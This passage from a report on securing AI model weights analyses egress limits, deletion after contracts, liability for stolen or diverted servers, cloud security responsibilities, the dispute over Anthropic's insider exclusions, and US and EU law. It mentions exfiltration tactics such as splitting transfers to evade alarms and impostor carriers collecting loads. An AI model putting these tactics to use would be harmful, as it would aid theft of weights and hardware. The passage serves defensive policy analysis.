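The last row assumes that each connection has its own limit of one megabit per second. If the limit applied to all ten together, splitting the file would save no time. Splitting could still evade an alarm triggered only by large single transfers, so the developer has to count the total data leaving by every route over weeks or months.

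A thief might also need only part of a model. Many large models consist of sections that specialise in different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. It therefore recommends setting limits as if the model were at most a tenth of its actual size. To keep the 93 days in this example, the developer would have to reduce the limit from 1 megabit per second to 0.1.

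A limit can easily become too loose, even in RAND's example figures. For researchers working directly with the weights, RAND suggests a total output of less than 1% of the model's size per year, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests that each researcher could have one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. That would allow a total of 600 gigabytes a year, more than the whole model at four bits per parameter.

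Strict limits on outgoing data are awkward for a public service. At level 4, RAND suggests that no more than 5% of the model's size should leave a protected site each year. For a one-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second, which is enough for roughly 260 words of plain English per second. A popular service needs far more than that from a single data centre. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence, while others said that they don't work and would badly harm legitimate use.

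Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress the model's answers and set a tighter limit on outgoing data. The paper also suggests that the most capable model could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected area, and the weaker model would write the full text for the user. This might suit an especially dangerous model, but users would get the weaker model's prose.

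A planned transfer needs an exception to the limit, because the developer would otherwise have to wait 93 days to open a data centre. The exception should cover only one file, one destination and perhaps an hour. If the developer leaves a fast connection open for frequent updates, a thief can use it too. In 2025 Anthropic said it still needed to reduce the exceptions to its security controls.

It also matters who operates the limit. On rented machines, the provider may run the network equipment and be able to change its settings. A limit built into the hardware is harder to change remotely, but it does not stop a technician from walking out with a drive.

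Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, and the developer can't withhold the model's answers because it sells them. It can look for suspicious patterns within and across accounts. For outside testers, Hurel and colleagues recommend a contract that forbids collecting answers for distillation.

### When the contract ends

Withdrawing accounts is the easiest task at the end of a contract, but companies still forget to do it. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords and access tokens that expire automatically, a checklist for ending each project, and a search for dormant accounts. They make the developer responsible for automatic expiry, and both parties responsible for the checklist and the contract terms. Automatic expiry is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if everyone involved has changed jobs.

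Their matrix rates lingering access as a high risk for people who can change a model or reach the computing infrastructure, but as not applicable for testers who can read the weights. That looks like a mistake, since a tester who keeps that access could copy the weights a year later.

If the provider has only encrypted copies of the weights and the developer controls every copy of the key, the developer can destroy the key to make all the provider's copies unreadable at once, including backups that nobody listed. This is much more reliable than finding and erasing each file. It doesn't work if the provider also has the key, or if its machines ever saved the weights unencrypted, for example in a file recording the contents of memory after a crash.

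Drives that may contain readable weights need to be erased or physically destroyed. RAND notes several cases of companies that threw away drives without properly destroying the data. Faulty drives are a particular problem because they may no longer respond to an erase command, although a specialist could still recover their contents. The manufacturer may also want a faulty drive back under warranty. A developer can prevent its return by requiring the provider to keep and destroy failed drives, and by paying for the replacements.

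Accelerators are less of a concern once they have been without power for a while, because their main memory loses its contents. But a rented machine may stay on between customers. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. The provider should therefore clear the memory before the next customer uses the machine and before a technician works on it while it is running.

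After all this, the developer still can't be certain that the weights are gone. The provider can sign a statement, produce the drives' erasure reports or film the drives being shredded, but each of these is evidence about a particular copy and doesn't rule out another made earlier. An auditor can't rule one out either, since a terabyte fits on one drive and a dishonest provider would not keep that drive in the data centre.

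The best evidence about deletion therefore comes from before the contract ended. A hidden copy is less likely if the log accounts for every approved copy, outgoing traffic stayed well below the model's size, and only attested machines received the key. Someone with physical access could still have defeated the attestation. If a copy appeared in public, a hidden watermark unique to each recipient could help identify its source, and Brown and colleagues found such watermarks efficient and reasonably robust. But if a provider ran its copy in private, the developer would have nothing to check for a watermark.

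## Who answers for lost or diverted hardware

When a shipment of servers disappears, the party that bore the risk at that moment takes the loss first. It can then try to recover the money from a carrier, a broker or an insurer.

### When the risk passes from seller to buyer

International sales often use Incoterms, standard delivery terms published by the International Chamber of Commerce. Under one of these terms, FCA (Free Carrier), the risk of loss passes to the buyer when the seller hands the goods to the carrier the buyer has chosen. Under another, DDP (Delivered Duty Paid), the seller bears the risk until the goods reach the agreed destination, cleared through customs and ready to unload. If servers vanished on the way from Taiwan to Texas, an FCA buyer would still have to pay for them, but a DDP buyer would not. Incoterms don't determine who owns the goods, so the parties have to agree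 on that separately.

American state law similarly distinguishes shipment contracts, where the risk passes at pickup, from destination contracts. In *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London v. Scents Corporation* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Florida law to a dispute over $351,543 of stolen perfume. A Texas company had ordered the perfume from three Florida suppliers and hired a broker to find a carrier. The broker promised a carrier with insurance for valuable goods but hired one without it, and thieves took the truck at a gas station.

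The suppliers' insurer paid them and sued the buyer for the money. A lower court sided with the buyer because the suppliers' shipping documents had described the perfume as "Toilet Preps" or not described it at all. The appeals court disagreed, ruling that the buyer bore the risk once the carrier had the perfume because the parties had not explicitly agreed on a destination contract. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider another of the buyer's arguments. The buyer had received only $50,000 from its own insurance, 14% of the value, and had dropped its lawsuit against the broker as "too costly".

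### What carriers have to pay

For road freight between American states, a federal law called the Carmack Amendment makes the carrier liable for lost goods. According to *Cargo Claim Liability of Domestic Motor Carriers and Freight Forwarders* (Jeffries and Sonneborn, 2025), the owner has to prove that the carrier received the goods in good condition, that it failed to deliver them in that condition, and the value of the loss. The owner doesn't have to prove how the loss happened. Carriers have a few defences, such as bad packing by the shipper or the act of a "public enemy", but courts generally apply the latter only to hostile armies, not to thieves.

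The carrier normally owes only the value of the goods. A compute provider can't claim the rent it would have earned from stolen servers unless it warned the carrier about that loss beforehand.

Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, a carrier can also reduce what it owes by agreeing in writing with the shipper on a lower value, if that value is reasonable in the circumstances. In *CorTrans Logistics, LLC v. Landstar Ligon, Inc.*, the Southern District of Indiana limited the carrier's liability for a stolen shipment of mobile phones to the $100,000 stated in the contract.

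The limits on international journeys can also be far below the value of expensive goods. Air and sea conventions express them in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on several major currencies. ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* gives the air limit as 26 SDR per kilogram, or about $35, since December 2024. The law firm Magraths gives 2 SDR per kilogram for the Hague-Visby Rules, which many countries apply to sea freight. For a $10 million load of servers in four crates, weighing 5,000 kilograms in total, the limits would work out as follows:

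| Journey | Limit | Most the carrier would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Road in the United States, with a contract like the one in CorTrans | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| International air | 26 SDR per kilogram | about $175,000 |
| Sea, Hague-Visby Rules | 2 SDR per kilogram | about $13,500 |
| Sea to or from the United States | $500 per package | $2,000 |

The US limit on a sea carrier's liability for lost cargo depends on what counts as a package. UK P&I Club's *No small package a big win for carriers under US COGSA* describes a lost cargo of 480 cartons on 24 pallets. Counting cartons would give a limit of $240,000, but the carrier wanted to count pallets, which would give $12,000. *2026 Snapshot* (Nolan, Kalogjera-Sackellares and Richards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal appeals court in New York let a carrier define the package as the pallet.

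Under the statute quoted by the Southern District of Texas, a shipper can avoid the $500 limit by declaring the nature and value of the goods in the bill of lading before shipment. But anyone who handles the document can then see what is worth stealing. A vague description gives thieves less information, but the carrier may not realise that the load needs extra protection.

### Brokers after the Montgomery ruling

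The Carmack Amendment doesn't cover brokers, because they never handle the goods. (It does cover freight forwarders, which collect and combine shipments and take responsibility for the journey.) Owners have therefore tried to sue brokers under state law for carelessly choosing a carrier. A federal law can block these suits because it stops states from enforcing rules related to brokers' prices, routes or services, but it has an exception for safety "with respect to motor vehicles".

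In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (May 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far that exception reaches. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his, which was stopped at the roadside. The broker, C.H. Robinson, had allegedly hired the other truck's operator despite its poor safety rating from federal regulators. The court ruled unanimously that Montgomery could sue the broker, because choosing a carrier concerns the trucks that will be on the road. It did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent.

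The ruling probably doesn't help the owner of stolen servers. Husch Blackwell's *Cargo Theft Claims Against Brokers Remain Preempted After Montgomery* lists four federal district court decisions from June to August 2026, all of which dismissed negligence or similar claims over missing cargo. In two of the cases, the broker had unknowingly hired an impostor, who took about $170,000 of bronze ingots in one and $190,000 of beef in the other. One of the four courts found that the danger of physical harm concerned safety but the loss of property through deception did not.

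District court decisions don't bind other courts, and an older appeals ruling on theft is now in doubt. In *Aspen v. Landstar*, the Eleventh Circuit blocked an insurer's negligence claim against a broker over a stolen load (Claims Journal, 2023). In June 2026 the same court said that *Montgomery* had abrogated *Aspen*. But it said so in *Hodge v. Molson Coors Beverage Company USA, LLC* (2026), a case about a crash, so it didn't have to consider whether the result for theft still holds.

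Montgomery may still affect theft indirectly. In July 2026 a Texas jury recommended $604 million in damages against C.H. Robinson and two other defendants over a crash that killed four people. LaPara and Griffin (2026) report in *A Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* that brokers have begun using fewer carriers and that some now pay much more for insurance. Using fewer unfamiliar carriers might keep out some of the trucking companies that criminals have bought. It would do less to stop impersonation, because a thief can use the name of a carrier with an excellent safety record.

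Owners can also sue a broker for breaking its contract, and courts occasionally extend a broker's liability beyond the contract. Armstrong Transport's *Lobster Heist* (2019) describes a ruling that made the broker Seneca Logistics liable for a stolen load of lobster worth more than $300,000, on the grounds that Seneca had put itself in a position to care for the cargo.

According to TIA's *Lobster Heist*, Seneca, the broker, sent its forms to a Gmail account and issued dispatch instructions within six minutes of getting them back. When the driver arrived, the warehouse asked Seneca to verify his identity, and Seneca confirmed that he was the right man. The check was sensible, but the thief had already deceived Seneca.

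### A $10 million load handed to an impostor

Suppose a compute provider in Texas buys $10 million of servers from a builder in California, on terms that pass the risk of loss to the buyer at pickup. The provider hires a broker, who books what appears to be a well-known carrier. A driver arrives at the builder's warehouse with the right reference number, the staff load his truck, and the servers disappear.

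The carrier whose name the thieves used probably owes nothing, because it never received the servers. Lane Powell's *Internet-Based Freight Brokerage Leads To Fraudulent Booking and Lost Freight* describes a similar theft of metal coils, booked by a man who claimed to represent a trucking company that had never heard of him. The court cleared that company but held another firm in the chain liable under the Carmack Amendment. The provider should therefore find out whether any genuine carrier accepted the job and passed it on. Even if one did, its contract might limit the claim to $100,000, or 1% of the $10 million loss, and a small trucking company might not be able to pay the full amount anyway.

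The claim against the broker depends mainly on the contract. If the broker promised in writing to verify the carrier's identity, or to use only carriers insured for the full value, the provider has a reasonable case. If the broker promised only to arrange transport, the case is much weaker. The broker may also lack the money to pay. Avalon's *Claims Corner* (2024) describes a broker whose insurer refused a $216,271 claim after a fraudulent carrier stole the load. The policy excluded dishonest acts by third parties, although the broker could have bought optional cover for them.

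The provider's best hope of recovering the loss is its own cargo insurance. An "all risks" policy covers every cause of loss that it doesn't exclude. Maritime Magazines' *Sunken Cargo Ship in the Pacific Highlights Need for Reliable Marine Insurance* cites a court ruling that such a policy covers theft by trick unless it expressly excludes it.

Some cargo policies have an exclusion, often called "voluntary parting", that lets the insurer refuse to pay when somebody hands over the goods willingly, even if a thief deceived them. Most don't, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. But a policy may limit cover per truck, so a provider with a $5 million limit would recover only half the value of a $10 million load. An insurer that pays can take over the provider's claims against the other parties, but it faces the same obstacles the provider did.

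The provider could still try to hold the seller responsible by arguing that the risk never passed, because the builder gave the servers to a thief instead of the chosen carrier. This argument seems strong if warehouse staff ignored a licence or number plate that didn't match the booking, but weaker if the provider's broker had told them the driver was genuine. The perfume case doesn't settle the point, because a real carrier had collected those goods before the theft.

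A well-insured provider would therefore lose its deductible and wait some months for new servers. An underinsured one could lose most of the $10 million, even though it had no contact with the thief and no staff at the warehouse.

### What exporters must know and check

Diversion harms the state, which relies on licences and penalties instead of compensation. Neither the seller nor the buyer has a loss to claim for.

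The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. A company that exports without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if it didn't realise it was breaking the law. When a sale to another country appears lawful, the seller's liability depends largely on what it knew, because it may not go ahead if it knows that the buyer plans to divert the goods. "Knowledge" includes awareness that diversion is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out.

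A seller can usually rely on what the customer says unless there is a warning sign. If there is, the seller has to investigate and hold back the goods until it has a satisfactory explanation or has consulted the Commerce Department. In May 2025 the department issued guidance on warning signs for AI chips. The signs include a customer that had never bought such chips before the controls began in October 2022, and a data centre that can't confirm it has the power and cooling to run them. The guidance doesn't create new offences, but a company that ignored one of these signs would find it harder to claim ignorance.

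The power check is useful because a large order needs a great deal of electricity. If each of the 750 servers in the Thai order had drawn 10 kilowatts, the buyer would have needed

750 × 10 kilowatts = 7.5 megawatts,

before cooling. The seller could have asked which building had that supply and then called the electricity company.

Documents from the customer are weaker evidence. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages from court records in the Thai case. One of the accused said that another company had a convincing website, with presentations and financial records. Tommy Shad English allegedly replied that he had faked such things weeks earlier.

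### Recent penalties

In the year to May 2026, the Commerce Department's export enforcement bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent illegally to China. According to Gerut, Applied Materials received the largest penalty, $252 million, for sending $126 million worth of chip-making equipment to China through a subsidiary in Korea. Cadence Design Systems accounted for another $95 million, and also accepted fines and forfeitures from the Justice Department in July 2025. Cadence admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university. The US government believes the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for nuclear and military simulations.

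Both companies paid penalties for what they or their own staff had done, so the two cases don't help much in predicting what would happen to a chip maker whose reseller's customer diverted a shipment.

The Applied Materials penalty was exactly twice the value of the goods. Whether a penalty of that size deters a seller from ignoring warning signs depends on the seller's profit margin and the chance of being penalized. A server builder that keeps 10% of the price would lose money on average if the chance of a penalty were above 5%, because the expected fine would then exceed its profit. For a chip company that keeps 60%, the chance would have to exceed 30%. This calculation leaves out prison sentences and damage to reputation, but it suggests that fines alone may be less of a deterrent to companies with larger margins.

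Detection may become more likely. According to Gerut, the Trump administration has asked for 1,077 positions at the bureau for fiscal 2027, which would double the export-control workforce. Investigations often take years, though, so more staff would not quickly lead to more penalties.

### How far a chip maker should answer for its resellers' customers

In FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), Jack Burnham considers the Supermicro case a clear failure of self-policing and wants Congress to impose stricter due diligence duties. He also wants to limit sales to Chinese companies inside the United States, where they can legally buy advanced chips.

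Another argument for holding the chip maker responsible is that it chooses its resellers and profits from a chip wherever it ends up. Greg Thomas, who runs the supply-chain monitoring firm ChainSentry, told Gerut that the industry's compliance culture had not kept up with the money available to smugglers. His firm would presumably gain business from stricter rules, but the prices buyers in China pay support his point about the money.

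Nvidia says it requires strict compliance from its partners, its checks have led to prosecutions, and it provides no service or support for diverted systems. The Thai order shows that a chip maker's checks can help stop a sale. Refusing support is less convincing as a deterrent, given the scale of smuggling that Epoch AI estimates. According to FDD, Nvidia dismissed earlier smuggling allegations as "tall tales".

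There is a good argument against making the chip maker pay for every diversion. It may be two or three sales away from the smuggler, with no contract between them. In the Supermicro case, insiders at the server builder allegedly helped deceive their own compliance staff, so the chip maker would have had even less chance of learning the truth. A chip maker that had to pay regardless of what it knew might stop selling to small, honest customers in countries such as Malaysia, much as brokers have dropped carriers since Montgomery.

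A lawsuit in Texas raises the same question for ordinary chips. Ukrainian civilians injured in Russian attacks argue that Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser failed in their duty to keep components out of Russian missiles and drones. The companies have asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales themselves.

That defence is stronger for cheap components than for AI accelerators. The world buys nearly a trillion chips a year, and no manufacturer could track each one. But an accelerator costs thousands of dollars, newer models can sign proof of their identity, and large customers install them by the thousand in buildings that someone can visit. It seems fair to hold a chip maker responsible for skipping checks it could reasonably have made, such as contacting a large end user directly or asking why delivered chips had never reported, but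 less fair to blame it for a deception those checks would have missed.

### Who could prevent each loss most cheaply

| Loss | Cheapest prevention | Who can do it | Who usually bears the cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor collects the load | Independent identity check before release | Broker and warehouse | Owner or its insurer |
| Thieves take the load from a genuine carrier | Secure parking and supervision | Carrier | Carrier up to its limit, then the owner or its insurer |
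| An invented buyer orders servers for diversion | Direct contact with the supposed end user | Seller | The state, unless it can penalise the seller |
| A real buyer diverts servers after delivery | Signed reports from the chips, with visits if they stop | Chip maker, with the seller's help | The state |

The liability rules work fairly well when a load is stolen from a genuine carrier. The carrier controls the truck and is liable without proof of fault. A low liability limit gives the carrier less reason to take care, but the shipper may have accepted that limit in return for a lower price.

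Liability rules work worst when an impostor collects the load, because the broker may owe nothing even if a few phone calls might have saved servers worth $10 million. If one such load in 1,000 went to an impostor, the average loss would be $10,000 per load, far more than the calls would cost. Owners can shift some of this loss by contract, requiring the broker to verify the carrier through an independent channel, accept liability if it doesn't, and carry insurance that covers third-party fraud. The broker will probably charge more, and the owner still has to make sure the warehouse knows whom to call.

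Export law gives sellers a reason to investigate suspicious buyers, but less reason to check for diversion once the servers have arrived. The chip maker could probably monitor the servers most cheaply, since it can build the necessary functions into every chip. But it loses no money when a customer diverts a server that has been paid for, so it has little financial reason to monitor them unless the law or its largest customers require it. The Chip Security Act would make chip makers more responsible for monitoring, though how much more depends on which checks the Commerce Department chooses.

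## Who answers for weights on a provider's machines

A carrier that loses a server owes the owner compensation by law, even if the sum is small. No equivalent rule covers a cloud company that loses a copy of a model. The developer has to rely mainly on its contract with the cloud company, because the new AI laws place most of their duties on the developer.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, network and the software that divides a machine between customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers what it puts there, including its data, programs and passwords. Microsoft and Google publish similar divisions.

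How the cloud provider and the customer divide responsibility for security depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system. If the customer buys a finished application instead, the provider does that work, and the customer is responsible for little more than its data and accounts.

This division suits the most common cloud failures. If a customer leaves a folder open to the internet, nobody needs to argue about whose mistake it was. It is much less helpful when the possible thief works for the cloud company, or when a protection needs both parties to act. Four duties for model weights are hard to assign for these reasons:

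| Duty | Provider's part | Developer's part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling staff with physical access | Vets technicians and guards the building | Encrypts the weights and controls the key | Encryption may not stop a technician with an interposer, and the developer can't vet the technician |
| Updating firmware | Installs the update | Refuses to send keys to outdated machines | If the provider is late, the developer must stop its service or accept a known flaw |
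| Keeping incident logs | Records door entries, repairs and administrators' actions | Records its own staff's log-ins and copies | Each party has only part of the evidence |
| Protecting copies held for resale | Stores and runs the copies | Delivers the model | The developer is a supplier, so the usual division doesn't fit |

Responsibility is most often confused when a cloud provider resells access to a developer's model. On Bedrock, AWS owns the accounts that hold the model, and the developer can't read the logs. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, the customer is the business that sends prompts, which has no duty to protect the weights. AWS does nearly all of the security work, but the developer would suffer most of the loss if the weights were stolen.

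### What the contracts cover

AWS's standard customer agreement requires AWS to take reasonable measures to help customers secure their content. It also excludes liability for the value of that content and for lost profits, and limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If a developer paid AWS $50 million in a year and then lost a model that had cost $200 million to train, the limit alone would leave at least $150 million of the training cost uncovered. Because of the exclusion for the value of content, the developer could recover almost nothing.

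Leading developers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret. The public doesn't know whether a cloud company would have to pay if its employee stole a model, how quickly it would have to report a suspected theft, or whether the developer could inspect the building and its entry records. Anthropic has said it requires partners to have equivalent controls, but it hasn't said what happens if a partner fails to maintain them.

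Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes an Anthropic officer responsible for checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. It also allows the company to remove passages from its public risk reports because of contractual obligations to third parties. Somebody at Anthropic should therefore notice if a contract is weaker than the policy, but outsiders cannot make the same comparison.

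### The dispute over Anthropic's 2025 policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), aimed to make its models "highly protected" against most attempts to steal their weights. The version of the policy in force from that month lists corporate espionage teams and internal employees among the attackers in scope. It excludes states that target the company and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks using previously unknown flaws. A footnote also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, but it doesn't define "insider".

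Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company had promised more than it could deliver. Oliver Habryka's argument has four steps:

1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Those three companies offer Claude in many regions, so its weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
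3. With support from a senior executive, an espionage team could reach the machines, and could change access records or redirect traffic to hide what it was doing.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and about a 50% chance that at least one had a team capable of it. He complained that Anthropic had made a specific promise about a class of attacker and was probably not keeping it.

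Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud deployment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the policy didn't cover the threat Habryka described because it excluded sophisticated insiders. Both replies could be true, because the standard Anthropic applied everywhere could still exclude threats from its partners' executives. Clinton's public reply therefore didn't answer Habryka's question, though Habryka says Clinton later pointed to the same exclusion by email.

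### The case for each reading

The wording favours Habryka. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and the policy deals with partners' environments in a separate clause, which requires Anthropic to document how models there will meet the standard. Anthropic's explanation of the exclusion, reprinted in the changelog of the company's 2026 policy, also refers to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That reasoning doesn't obviously extend to the staff of three cloud companies. Habryka estimates that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he asked had expected 50 to 100.

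The wider reading would also have the strange effect of weakening Anthropic's promise as the number of possible thieves grew. Each time Anthropic sent its weights to another company, that company's staff would gain access to the machines and so move from the list of attackers Anthropic promises to resist to the list it doesn't.

Ordinary security practice supports Anthropic's reading, since it often treats anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employs them. The definition Karnofsky cited, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes contractors and vendors. People with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons at either company.

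The purpose of the standard also supports Karnofsky's view. In 2025 Anthropic was chiefly worried that its models might help individuals or small groups of terrorists make weapons. A theft by Microsoft for commercial reasons would be a serious crime, but it would not by itself put the model in a terrorist's hands. The three companies also have strong reasons not to steal a model. Executives could go to prison, and other cloud customers might leave. All three have also invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and a theft could reduce the value of those investments.

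The exclusion for about ten highly capable groups may be a better defence for Anthropic than the one for insiders. Habryka doubted that it covered the cloud companies, partly because their staff wouldn't need an unknown flaw to steal weights from their own machines. But the policy excludes groups by their capabilities, whatever method they use. Google employs researchers to find unknown flaws, and is probably among the ten best private organisations at it. Whether a company without state backing has "state-level resourcing" is debatable, though Google, Amazon and Microsoft each earn more in a year than many governments.

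Later in the discussion Karnofsky narrowed his position. He wrote that he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to systems. The attackers he considered in scope included partners' employees who had access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details. Habryka replied that he thought Anthropic was unlikely to have this protection.

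By then the two men largely agreed that the promise covered a technician at a cloud company, but disagreed about whether Anthropic was keeping it. Others in the discussion defended the cloud companies' security. One pointed to AWS's Nitro servers, which AWS designed without any function that lets its staff log in and read a customer's data, and to an outside review that found no gaps in that design. This is good evidence that the design would stop a curious administrator, but weaker evidence that it would stop an organised team with physical access and an executive's support, given the attacks researchers have since carried out with cheap devices on the memory bus.

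Habryka seems right about the ordinary meaning of the 2025 policy. His claim that Anthropic was breaking it is plausible but unproven. Settling it would require evidence that isn't public, such as how Anthropic's partners separate physical access from control of the software.

### What later versions changed

In the 2025 discussion, Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification in the next version of the policy. Habryka had suggested adding an explicit exception for major compute providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made none of these changes. It dropped the list of attackers and the clause on partners' environments, and included a commitment to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

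Most of the disputed wording moved to the Risk Report Anthropic published the same month. Corporate espionage is still in scope, and sophisticated insiders are still excluded. The nearly unchanged definition still leaves unclear whether a cloud company's employee counts as an insider.

Anthropic's reason for the exclusion changed. In 2025 it wrote that the risks from its models did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In 2026 it wrote that defending against them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is more candid but less reassuring to a developer's partners and customers.

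Most of the ten notable controls the report lists govern how people use Anthropic's accounts and devices. For example, only devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems containing weights. But a technician can remove or attach a server part without logging in to an Anthropic account. The limits on outgoing data and on where the cloud can store weights are more relevant, but only if the provider can't change them.

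Anthropic then revised the policy several more times. Anthropic's (2026) summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no change to the treatment of insiders or partners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company published its next Risk Report five weeks later, and it still excluded sophisticated insiders, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said in the Risk Report that no frontier developer could yet resist such insiders or the most capable states, and warned that its own exposure was growing as it added computing power from providers of "uneven security maturity". The public version omits caveats from six of the ten controls without showing which six, so readers can't tell whether the weak points are on Anthropic's side or its partners'.

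Anthropic now depends on the rest of the industry for stronger protection. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing security measures but moved RAND's level 4 from its own commitments to its recommendations for all developers. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that one company might not be able to implement some of the strictest measures alone.

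One of those recommendations partly answers Habryka's question for future models. If a credible safety regime bound the whole industry, Anthropic would not expect the companies under it to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft, which both develop models, could then be trusted to host weights because a regulator would supervise them. No such regime exists yet, and an employee of a supervised company could still steal weights.

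The later versions therefore leave the dispute unresolved. Anthropic could resolve it with one sentence stating whether a cloud company's technicians and executives are in scope. This would give attackers little help, because they can already see which clouds offer Claude.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that could cause severe harm. It covers access control, suppliers and independent audits in general terms, but doesn't set a separate standard for a partner's data centre. In 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators that would keep weights encrypted until they reached an authorised chip, and for better physical security in data centres. These were proposals for the industry and don't bind OpenAI's own providers.

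The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels. It recommends roughly level 2 for a model that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. This gives outsiders a definite standard to check against, but Google DeepMind asks only for security "generally aligned" with a level, which leaves room to omit a requirement.

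Google also owns much of the infrastructure that runs its models, so it has less need for a rule about other companies' staff. The exception is Gemini on customers' premises, where the customer has the machines. A general promise about Google's security doesn't show how much of that security still applies once the model is on those machines.

Of the three companies, Anthropic had the most specific text about partners in 2025, which is partly why Habryka could accuse it of breaking a promise. A vaguer policy would have been harder to criticise, so companies may learn to write less unless the law requires them to be specific.

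### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". That phrase covers a cloud company's technician whether or not he counts as an insider, but developers can choose which safeguards against him to commit to in their frameworks.

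Under the law, developers face monetary penalties if they break the promises they chose to make in their published frameworks, according to Anthropic, which supported the bill. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

This would change a dispute like Habryka's. Anthropic addresses its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says also covers the protection of weights. If that document promised protection against corporate espionage, the attorney general could ask whether that included protection against Amazon's staff, and could demand evidence that a blogger has no power to demand.

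SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report a thief who copied a model and used it quietly for commercial work. The misuse of Mythos through a contractor's access probably would not have required a report either, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

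Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes a wider federal rule that would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one has been harmed (Anthropic, 2026). This seems better suited to weights, because a stolen copy may cause harm months later, when it is too late for a warning to help.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

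Neither law requires a cloud company to protect another developer's weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may have duties as developers of their own models, but these don't extend to other developers' models that they host. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated companies that rent out large computing clusters, mainly by making them identify their customers, but the governor vetoed it.

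### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places the duty more firmly on the developer. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act calls this company the "provider", meaning the developer and not the cloud company. A developer can hire others to guard a data centre but can't transfer its legal responsibility to them. This is nearly the opposite of the shared responsibility model, under which the cloud company is responsible for physical security.

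The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Under its security chapter, developers should specify which attackers their measures are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The recommended measures include a register of every device and location that stores the weights, strong encryption, and limits on who can enter the data centre. A developer that rents machines could do little of this without its provider's help, so the code gives it a reason to require that help in the contract.

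The code is voluntary, but a developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories have five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, to send an initial report. Unlike in California, they must report the breach even if nobody has been injured. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

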